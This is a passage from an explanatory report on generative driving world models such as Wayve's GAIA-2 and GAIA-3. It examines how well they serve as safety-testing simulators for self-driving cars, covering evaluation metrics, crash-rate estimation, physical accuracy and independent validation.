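In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) instead took dangerous driving from the CARLA simulator, where a car could steer and accelerate at random without hurting anyone, and mixed it with real video. On real footage that the model had not seen, the average gap between the requested path and the path in the generated video fell from 1.18 to 0.86, compared with 0.58 for genuine video. This test covered ordinary driving. For dangerous manoeuvres, they relied on people's judgements, which favoured their model. Simulated crashes are easy to collect, but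 a world model trained on them also learns the simulator's scripted behaviour. Russell and colleagues say that GAIA-2's training data needs, among other additions, more examples of rare and safety-critical events, especially ones involving people.

### Placing the danger with boxes

In the second kind of scenario, another road user causes the danger. Engineers draw up a sequence of 3D boxes for a car that brakes suddenly, overtakes or speeds through a junction, and GAIA-2 generates video of a car following them. For unusual arrangements, the team turned on guidance, which exaggerates a condition's effect, as it did in GAIA-1. The team can limit guidance to the parts of the image that the boxes affect, so the rest of the street still looks natural.

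The safe endings in the training data matter less here, because the engineers decide where the dangerous car goes. They can also repeat the test exactly. The Wisconsin model offers some evidence that box control works even for unrecorded paths. When the group moved a vehicle's boxes sideways, the generated vehicle moved 96% as far on average. When they moved a pedestrian's boxes, the pedestrian moved 84% as far.

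But a car that follows boxes does not react to the driving model. If the driving model brakes early and leaves a gap, the other car still follows its planned path, even where a human driver would have used the gap. The hand-built simulator has the same weakness, although GAIA-2 produces better pictures. Boxes are suitable for testing whether the driving model notices a car running a red light and brakes in time. To test how it negotiates who goes first on a narrow street, engineers need GAIA-2 to predict what the other driver will do, so the test depends on behaviour that GAIA-2 learned from recordings.

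Engineers could combine the two by using boxes to move a car into a dangerous position, then removing the boxes so that the world model predicts what happens next. The Wisconsin group trained its model for this by hiding all the boxes after a random moment.

### What Wayve measured

Russell and colleagues evaluated GAIA-2 on 1,024 generated samples, using four measures besides the training loss. Two of them, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and the Fréchet DINO Distance, compare the appearance of generated and real images. An image network turns every picture into a list of features. If m and C are the average and the covariance (the spread and correlation) of the features of real images, and m′ and C′ are those of generated ones, the squared distance is

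d² = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½).

The first term grows if generated images differ from real ones on average, and the second grows if their variety differs. A lower distance is better. FID uses an older image-recognition network, while the DINO version uses DINOv2's features. The team found the DINO version less noisy, and its score kept improving until later in training. Both compare whole collections of images, so a rare error, such as one car in a thousand passing through a lamp post, would barely change the score.

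The Fréchet Video Motion Distance applies the same idea to movement by tracking points through each video and comparing how they move in the generated and real collections. It can reveal jittery or sliding objects, but a smooth swerve counts as good motion whether or not a real driver would have swerved.

The fourth measure checks whether road users appear where the boxes put them. A separate network marks the pixels that belong to each kind of object in the generated video, and the team divides the area shared by the marked pixels and the box by the total area they cover together. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50 ÷ 150, or one third. This measure is the most useful of the four for testing, because a box-controlled scenario doesn't test the intended situation if the car is in the wrong place.

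All four improved as training went on, though the small sample made them noisy. The training loss on held-out locations agreed best with people's preferences. The team measured all of this on clips generated from scratch, so the scores don't cover continuation, the mode in which errors build up and other drivers must respond to the ego vehicle. The report also doesn't compare the scores with those of GAIA-1 or other companies' models.

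None of these measures involves a driving model, so they can't show whether such a model behaves the same way in generated video as on the road. Wayve took up that question with GAIA-3. Wang, Yang and colleagues at Waymo had already shown in *Drive&Gen* (2025) that video can look realistic and still be less useful for testing a driving model. They generated copies of real scenes, with the same road layout and the same boxes for other road users. A driving model then planned ten paths from the real video and ten from the copy, and a statistical test checked whether the two sets differed by more than chance. The test found no difference in 69.6% of scenes, compared with about 95% expected for perfect copies.

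When Wang and colleagues removed the boxes, other cars appeared in different places and the share of scenes that passed the driving test fell to 55.3%. A standard measure of video realism improved slightly, from 39.9 to 39.0, so a developer who relied on it would have missed that the traffic was wrong. The driving test is also lenient. More than half the scenes passed with other cars in the wrong places, presumably because those cars often made no difference to the best path. The driving model also only planned in this experiment, and its choices never changed the video, so the test could not show how other road users would respond to it.

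## GAIA-3 and the use of generated video as safety evidence, 2025 to 2026

Wayve launched GAIA-3 on 2 December 2025 as a tool for evaluating driving models. It has 15 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as GAIA-2, and its tokenizer is twice as large (James, 2025, *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*). Wayve pre-trained it on ten times as much data, from several continents and types of vehicle.

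GAIA-3 has three new modes for testing. The first generates hypothetical hazards from a recorded drive. According to *Wayve*, an independent technical summary last updated in March 2026, engineers change the ego vehicle's path while everything else in the scene stays the same, which is known as "world-on-rails". They can send the car towards a side-on or head-on collision, or generate versions of the track tests run by Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, such as approaching a stationary car or turning across the path of an oncoming one.

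The second mode, embodiment transfer, shows a recorded scene as the cameras on a different vehicle would have captured it. Wayve needs some footage from the new vehicle but does not have to drive both vehicles along the same route. A carmaker with a new camera layout could therefore reuse an existing set of tests. The third mode changes lighting, textures and weather but keeps the layout and movement of the scene.

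Wayve also said early studies showed that GAIA-3's simulated testing "closely mirrors" results on the road, and that the share of synthetic tests rejected as unusable had fallen fivefold. James gives no baseline for either result, so the fivefold fall could be from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. Wayve appears not to have published a technical report on GAIA-3, as it did for the first two models. How much the fall matters also depends on why Wayve rejects tests. The *Wayve* summary mentions a check against lidar, which measures distances with a laser. That check would catch a building in the wrong place, but not an oncoming driver who reacts unrealistically.

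If the claim about road results means only that driving models that do better in GAIA-3 also do better on the road, Wayve can use GAIA-3 to choose between two versions of its software. Safety evidence requires more, because a simulator can rank versions correctly and still make all of them look too safe. High overall agreement with road results can also mislead. Suppose a driving model handles 95 of 100 road situations well and fails in five. If it passes all 100 in the simulator, the simulator matches the road results 95% of the time but misses every failure. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly recommends reporting rare events separately, because average city driving is a weak test.

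The accuracy of such tests began to matter more in September 2026. On 3 September, Wayve and Uber opened supervised rides in electric Ford Mustangs to the public across London, except at the airports. On 22 September, Mercedes-Benz signed a production deal to put Wayve's software in its cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars within 2 years*). Both the London rides and the Mercedes cars still need a human driver, and removing that driver would require much stronger evidence.

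### Running a closed-loop test

A closed-loop test with a world model would go like this:

1. The driving model receives a few seconds of recorded video that ends just before the situation of interest.
2. It chooses its steering and speed.
3. A separate model of the vehicle calculates how the car moves in response, given its weight, brakes and tyres.
4. The world model generates what each camera would see from the new position, including whatever other road users have done in the meantime.
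5. The driving model receives these images and chooses again, until the situation has passed or the car has crashed.

Someone then has to score the generated video. A hand-built simulator tracks every object's position, so it registers collisions automatically. A world model such as GAIA-3 produces only images, with no record of whether the generated car touched the generated cyclist. Yang and colleagues trained a second network to score such video. They trained it on drives in the CARLA simulator, which logs every collision and other fault, and then applied it to realistic video from their world model. This network makes mistakes too, so a wrong test result can come from either the world model or the scorer.

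Wayve seems to use GAIA-3 mainly to alter recorded scenes. According to the *Wayve* summary, the company runs closed-loop tests in a different simulator, Ghost Gym, which reconstructs recorded streets in 3D and models the vehicle's movement. Wayve was exploring how the GAIA models could control pedestrians and cyclists in Ghost Gym, which the summary describes as an open research challenge. The summary is not a Wayve document, and the company may have since combined the two systems more closely.

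World-on-rails has the same weakness as GAIA-2's boxes, in that other road users do not react to the driving model. If the driving model brakes for a cyclist where the original driver did not, the car behind runs into it, and engineers would have to discount that crash. The advantage is that no other road user can make an invented swerve that saves a bad driving model from a crash. But world-on-rails is a poor test of merging, where the outcome depends on whether someone else makes room.

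### Learning about danger from careful drivers

To test merging, engineers need a world model that predicts how other people react, including to bad driving. More recordings of ordinary traffic will not help much. If GAIA-3's data resembles GAIA-2's, ten times as much data would still include only about five crashes at the average US crash rate.

Fleets record many more near misses than crashes, but *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* explains why near misses are a poor substitute for crash data. Almost every dangerous encounter in a driving log ended safely, partly because the safety driver stepped in before it got worse. A network can learn from near misses what a skid looks like, but they bias it toward predicting that the skid will end safely. This is consistent with the Wisconsin group's tests, in which Vista and GEM avoided about nine in ten of the real crashes.

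The best reply is that developers can add the missing outcomes and may not need many. Yang and colleagues used 88,000 simulated clips from CARLA and more than 4 million real ones, so about 2% of the clips were simulated. Their model followed a real car's path more closely than Vista did even without the simulated clips, so those clips account for only part of its advantage.

Both groups also examined whether better predictions help distinguish good driving from bad. The Wisconsin group took 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded drives, in which two driving models proposed different paths and only one succeeded. Their world model generated a future for each path, and a formula scored it for safety, progress and comfort. This picked the successful path more reliably than the same procedure with Vista. Yang and colleagues reported a 25% improvement from choosing between driving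 models in a similar way. But success in NAVSIM is itself determined by a simulation, in which other road users follow their recorded paths. The results therefore show agreement between two simulators, which is weaker evidence than agreement with real driving outcomes.

The Wisconsin group ran a test closer to real driving in February and March 2026, when they moved a dummy pedestrian on a cart across the path of a research van. They had not trained their world model on footage from the van, but report that it could still help to choose between actions. The experiment shows that the method works on unfamiliar camera images. However, a person drove throughout and the van never followed the paths selected using the world model, so the group could not compare predicted outcomes with real ones.

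None of these groups tested GAIA-3, and Wayve may have added crash footage to the model's training data. Wayve could check whether the bias remains by giving GAIA-3 dashcam footage of the seconds before real crashes and counting how many of the crashes it reproduces.

### Plausible video and wrong physics

Even a world model trained on plenty of crashes might get the physics wrong. A car's braking distance on a level road is roughly

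d = v² ÷ (2μg),

where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and μ measures the tyres' grip. At 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres a second, a car with a grip of 0.7, typical of a dry road, stops in about 13 metres. On packed snow, with a grip of about 0.2, it needs 46. A generated car that stops on snow in 20 metres could look perfectly natural to a viewer, and a driving model tested behind it would face the wrong problem.

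In *WorldLens*, Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) scored driving world models on appearance, geometry, physics and behaviour, and collected human ratings of about 26,000 videos. No model did well on everything. Those with the most convincing textures often violated physics, while those with stable geometry behaved less realistically. GAIA-3's sharper textures and road signs are therefore weak evidence that its cars brake correctly. Wayve says GAIA-3's larger size gives it a "more faithful representation of real-world physics and causality", but James reports no measurement of this.

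This is hard to measure with real recordings. An ideal test would repeat the same manoeuvre at the same speed and change only the grip, then repeat it with a heavier vehicle. Public driving datasets generally contain no such matched sets, as *VehDyn* (2026) points out, and the hand-built simulators that could produce them are used mainly to test driving models. An older benchmark, ACT-Bench, estimates the ego vehicle's path from the generated video and compares it with the command. That can show whether the model followed the command, but not whether a real car could have.

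Wayve has a good answer for the ego vehicle. The earlier GAIA models took speed and curvature as inputs, not pedal positions, so a separate vehicle model can calculate how quickly the car slows on snow, and the world model only has to show the view from the resulting position. Other vehicles in a world-on-rails scene move as real vehicles did, so their motion is also physically correct unless engineers have changed the weather. The doubt about physical accuracy is most serious when GAIA generates other road users' movements itself, which is also when it would be most useful as a simulator.

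### How often a generated hazard happens

Engineers choose which hazards to generate, so the number of crashes in a set of tests doesn't show how many to expect on the road. To estimate that, they have to combine two quantities for every type of situation:

crashes per mile = Σ (occurrences per mile × chance of a crash in each)

The first quantity can come from road data, leaving only the second to simulation. Wayve's GAIA-2 release, reproduced by Automotive World, similarly took its crash rates from US road statistics. This approach is the best reply to the complaint that nobody knows how common a generated hazard is, but it works only if the simulator gets the second quantity right.

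Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. Recordings show that another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles. In simulation, the driving model crashes in 1 of every 1,000 such cut-ins. The estimate is

(1 ÷ 10,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 crash per 10 million miles.

Suppose that simulated drivers back off slightly more readily than real ones, and that the true rate is 3 crashes per 1,000 cut-ins, or one crash per 3.3 million miles. More simulation would not correct the estimate. After a million simulated cut-ins and 1,000 crashes, the engineers would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.94 to 1.06 crashes per 1,000 cut-ins. This narrow interval excludes the true rate because it accounts only for sampling error within the simulator, not for the simulator's own inaccuracy.

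Real driving could expose the error, but slowly. If the true rate were 3 crashes per 1,000 cut-ins, a car would have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 real cut-ins without a crash. At one cut-in per 10,000 miles, that would take 10 million miles of driving. Wayve's supervised rides also provide less evidence per mile than driverless ones, because when a safety driver takes over during a cut-in, Wayve would need a simulator to work out whether the car would have crashed.

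Waymo has far more driverless experience than Wayve to check a simulator against. Waymo (2026) put its total at nearly 200 million miles when it announced the Waymo World Model in February, which at the invented rate above would include 20,000 dangerous cut-ins. The model generates lidar data as well as camera images. In one example, a simulation starts from a real event and switches to generated images as Waymo's car evades a vehicle going the wrong way. Another version can simulate longer scenes with much less computing power. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes very large-scale closed-loop simulation that uses explicit records of objects and road layout alongside learned representations. Such records should make it easier to tell whether a simulated car has hit something. Wayve's reliance on cameras makes its approach cheaper to put in ordinary cars,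 but Wayve has to prove more about GAIA-3 from images alone.

### Who checks the simulator

Wayve builds the driving model, the world model used to test it and the checks used to choose which tests to keep. This would be a problem even if everyone involved were scrupulous, because the driving model and the world model learn from much of the same footage. If mobility scooters are rare in that footage, the driving model may handle them badly, and GAIA-3 may seldom generate one or may generate one that moves like a bicycle. The test would then miss the driving model's weakness.

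Wayve's main answer is its work with WMG, a University of Warwick research and teaching department. Their first joint project, DriveSafeAI, had government funding and an independent advisory committee, according to the University of Warwick's *Test Environment*. It produced a framework called OASISS for judging the datasets used to train and test self-driving systems. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes three steps. Assessors first check whether the data includes the conditions the car may meet, such as occasional snow in London. They then check whether those conditions appear in the data about as often as they occur in reality. Finally, the developer can argue that the car is safe despite any gaps in the data.

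The second step addresses part of the frequency problem. This step is easier for rain than for dangerous cut-ins, because weather stations record rain everywhere but nobody keeps a similar count of close calls. Even if a dataset contains the right number of cut-ins, the drivers in them may behave unrealistically.

That is closer to the subject of DriveSafeSim, the second project by Wayve and WMG. Zenzic, which helps to deliver Britain's self-driving vehicle programme, says in its project description, *DriveSafeSim*, that the partners will develop a "Fidelity Assurance Framework" meant to assess how faithful a simulator is, both in the conditions it covers and in the behaviour it produces. Elsewhere, Zenzic calls the qualification of virtual testing tools a "critical blocker". The description lists objectives but no results, so the project does not yet support Wayve's statement that GAIA-3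 closely mirrors the road. It does suggest that Wayve and the government regard the question as unsettled.

Regulators already ask for this kind of evidence in some cases. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, lets manufacturers simulate scenarios that are hard to stage if they show that the tool is valid for the scenario and that its results correlate with physical tests. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and leaves the detailed requirements to regulations. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use.

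GAIA-3's versions of the Euro NCAP tests are a practical place to start, because engineers can run the same tests on a track. WMG could choose the speeds and distances, have Wayve submit GAIA-3's predictions in advance, and then run the real car. Some tests would need to be hard enough for the car to fail, because if it passed them all, a simulator that always predicted a pass would look accurate. Track tests use dummy cars and pedestrians on fixed paths, so checking how well GAIA-3 predicts human reactions would require recordings of real near misses and crashes that Wayve had never used for training.
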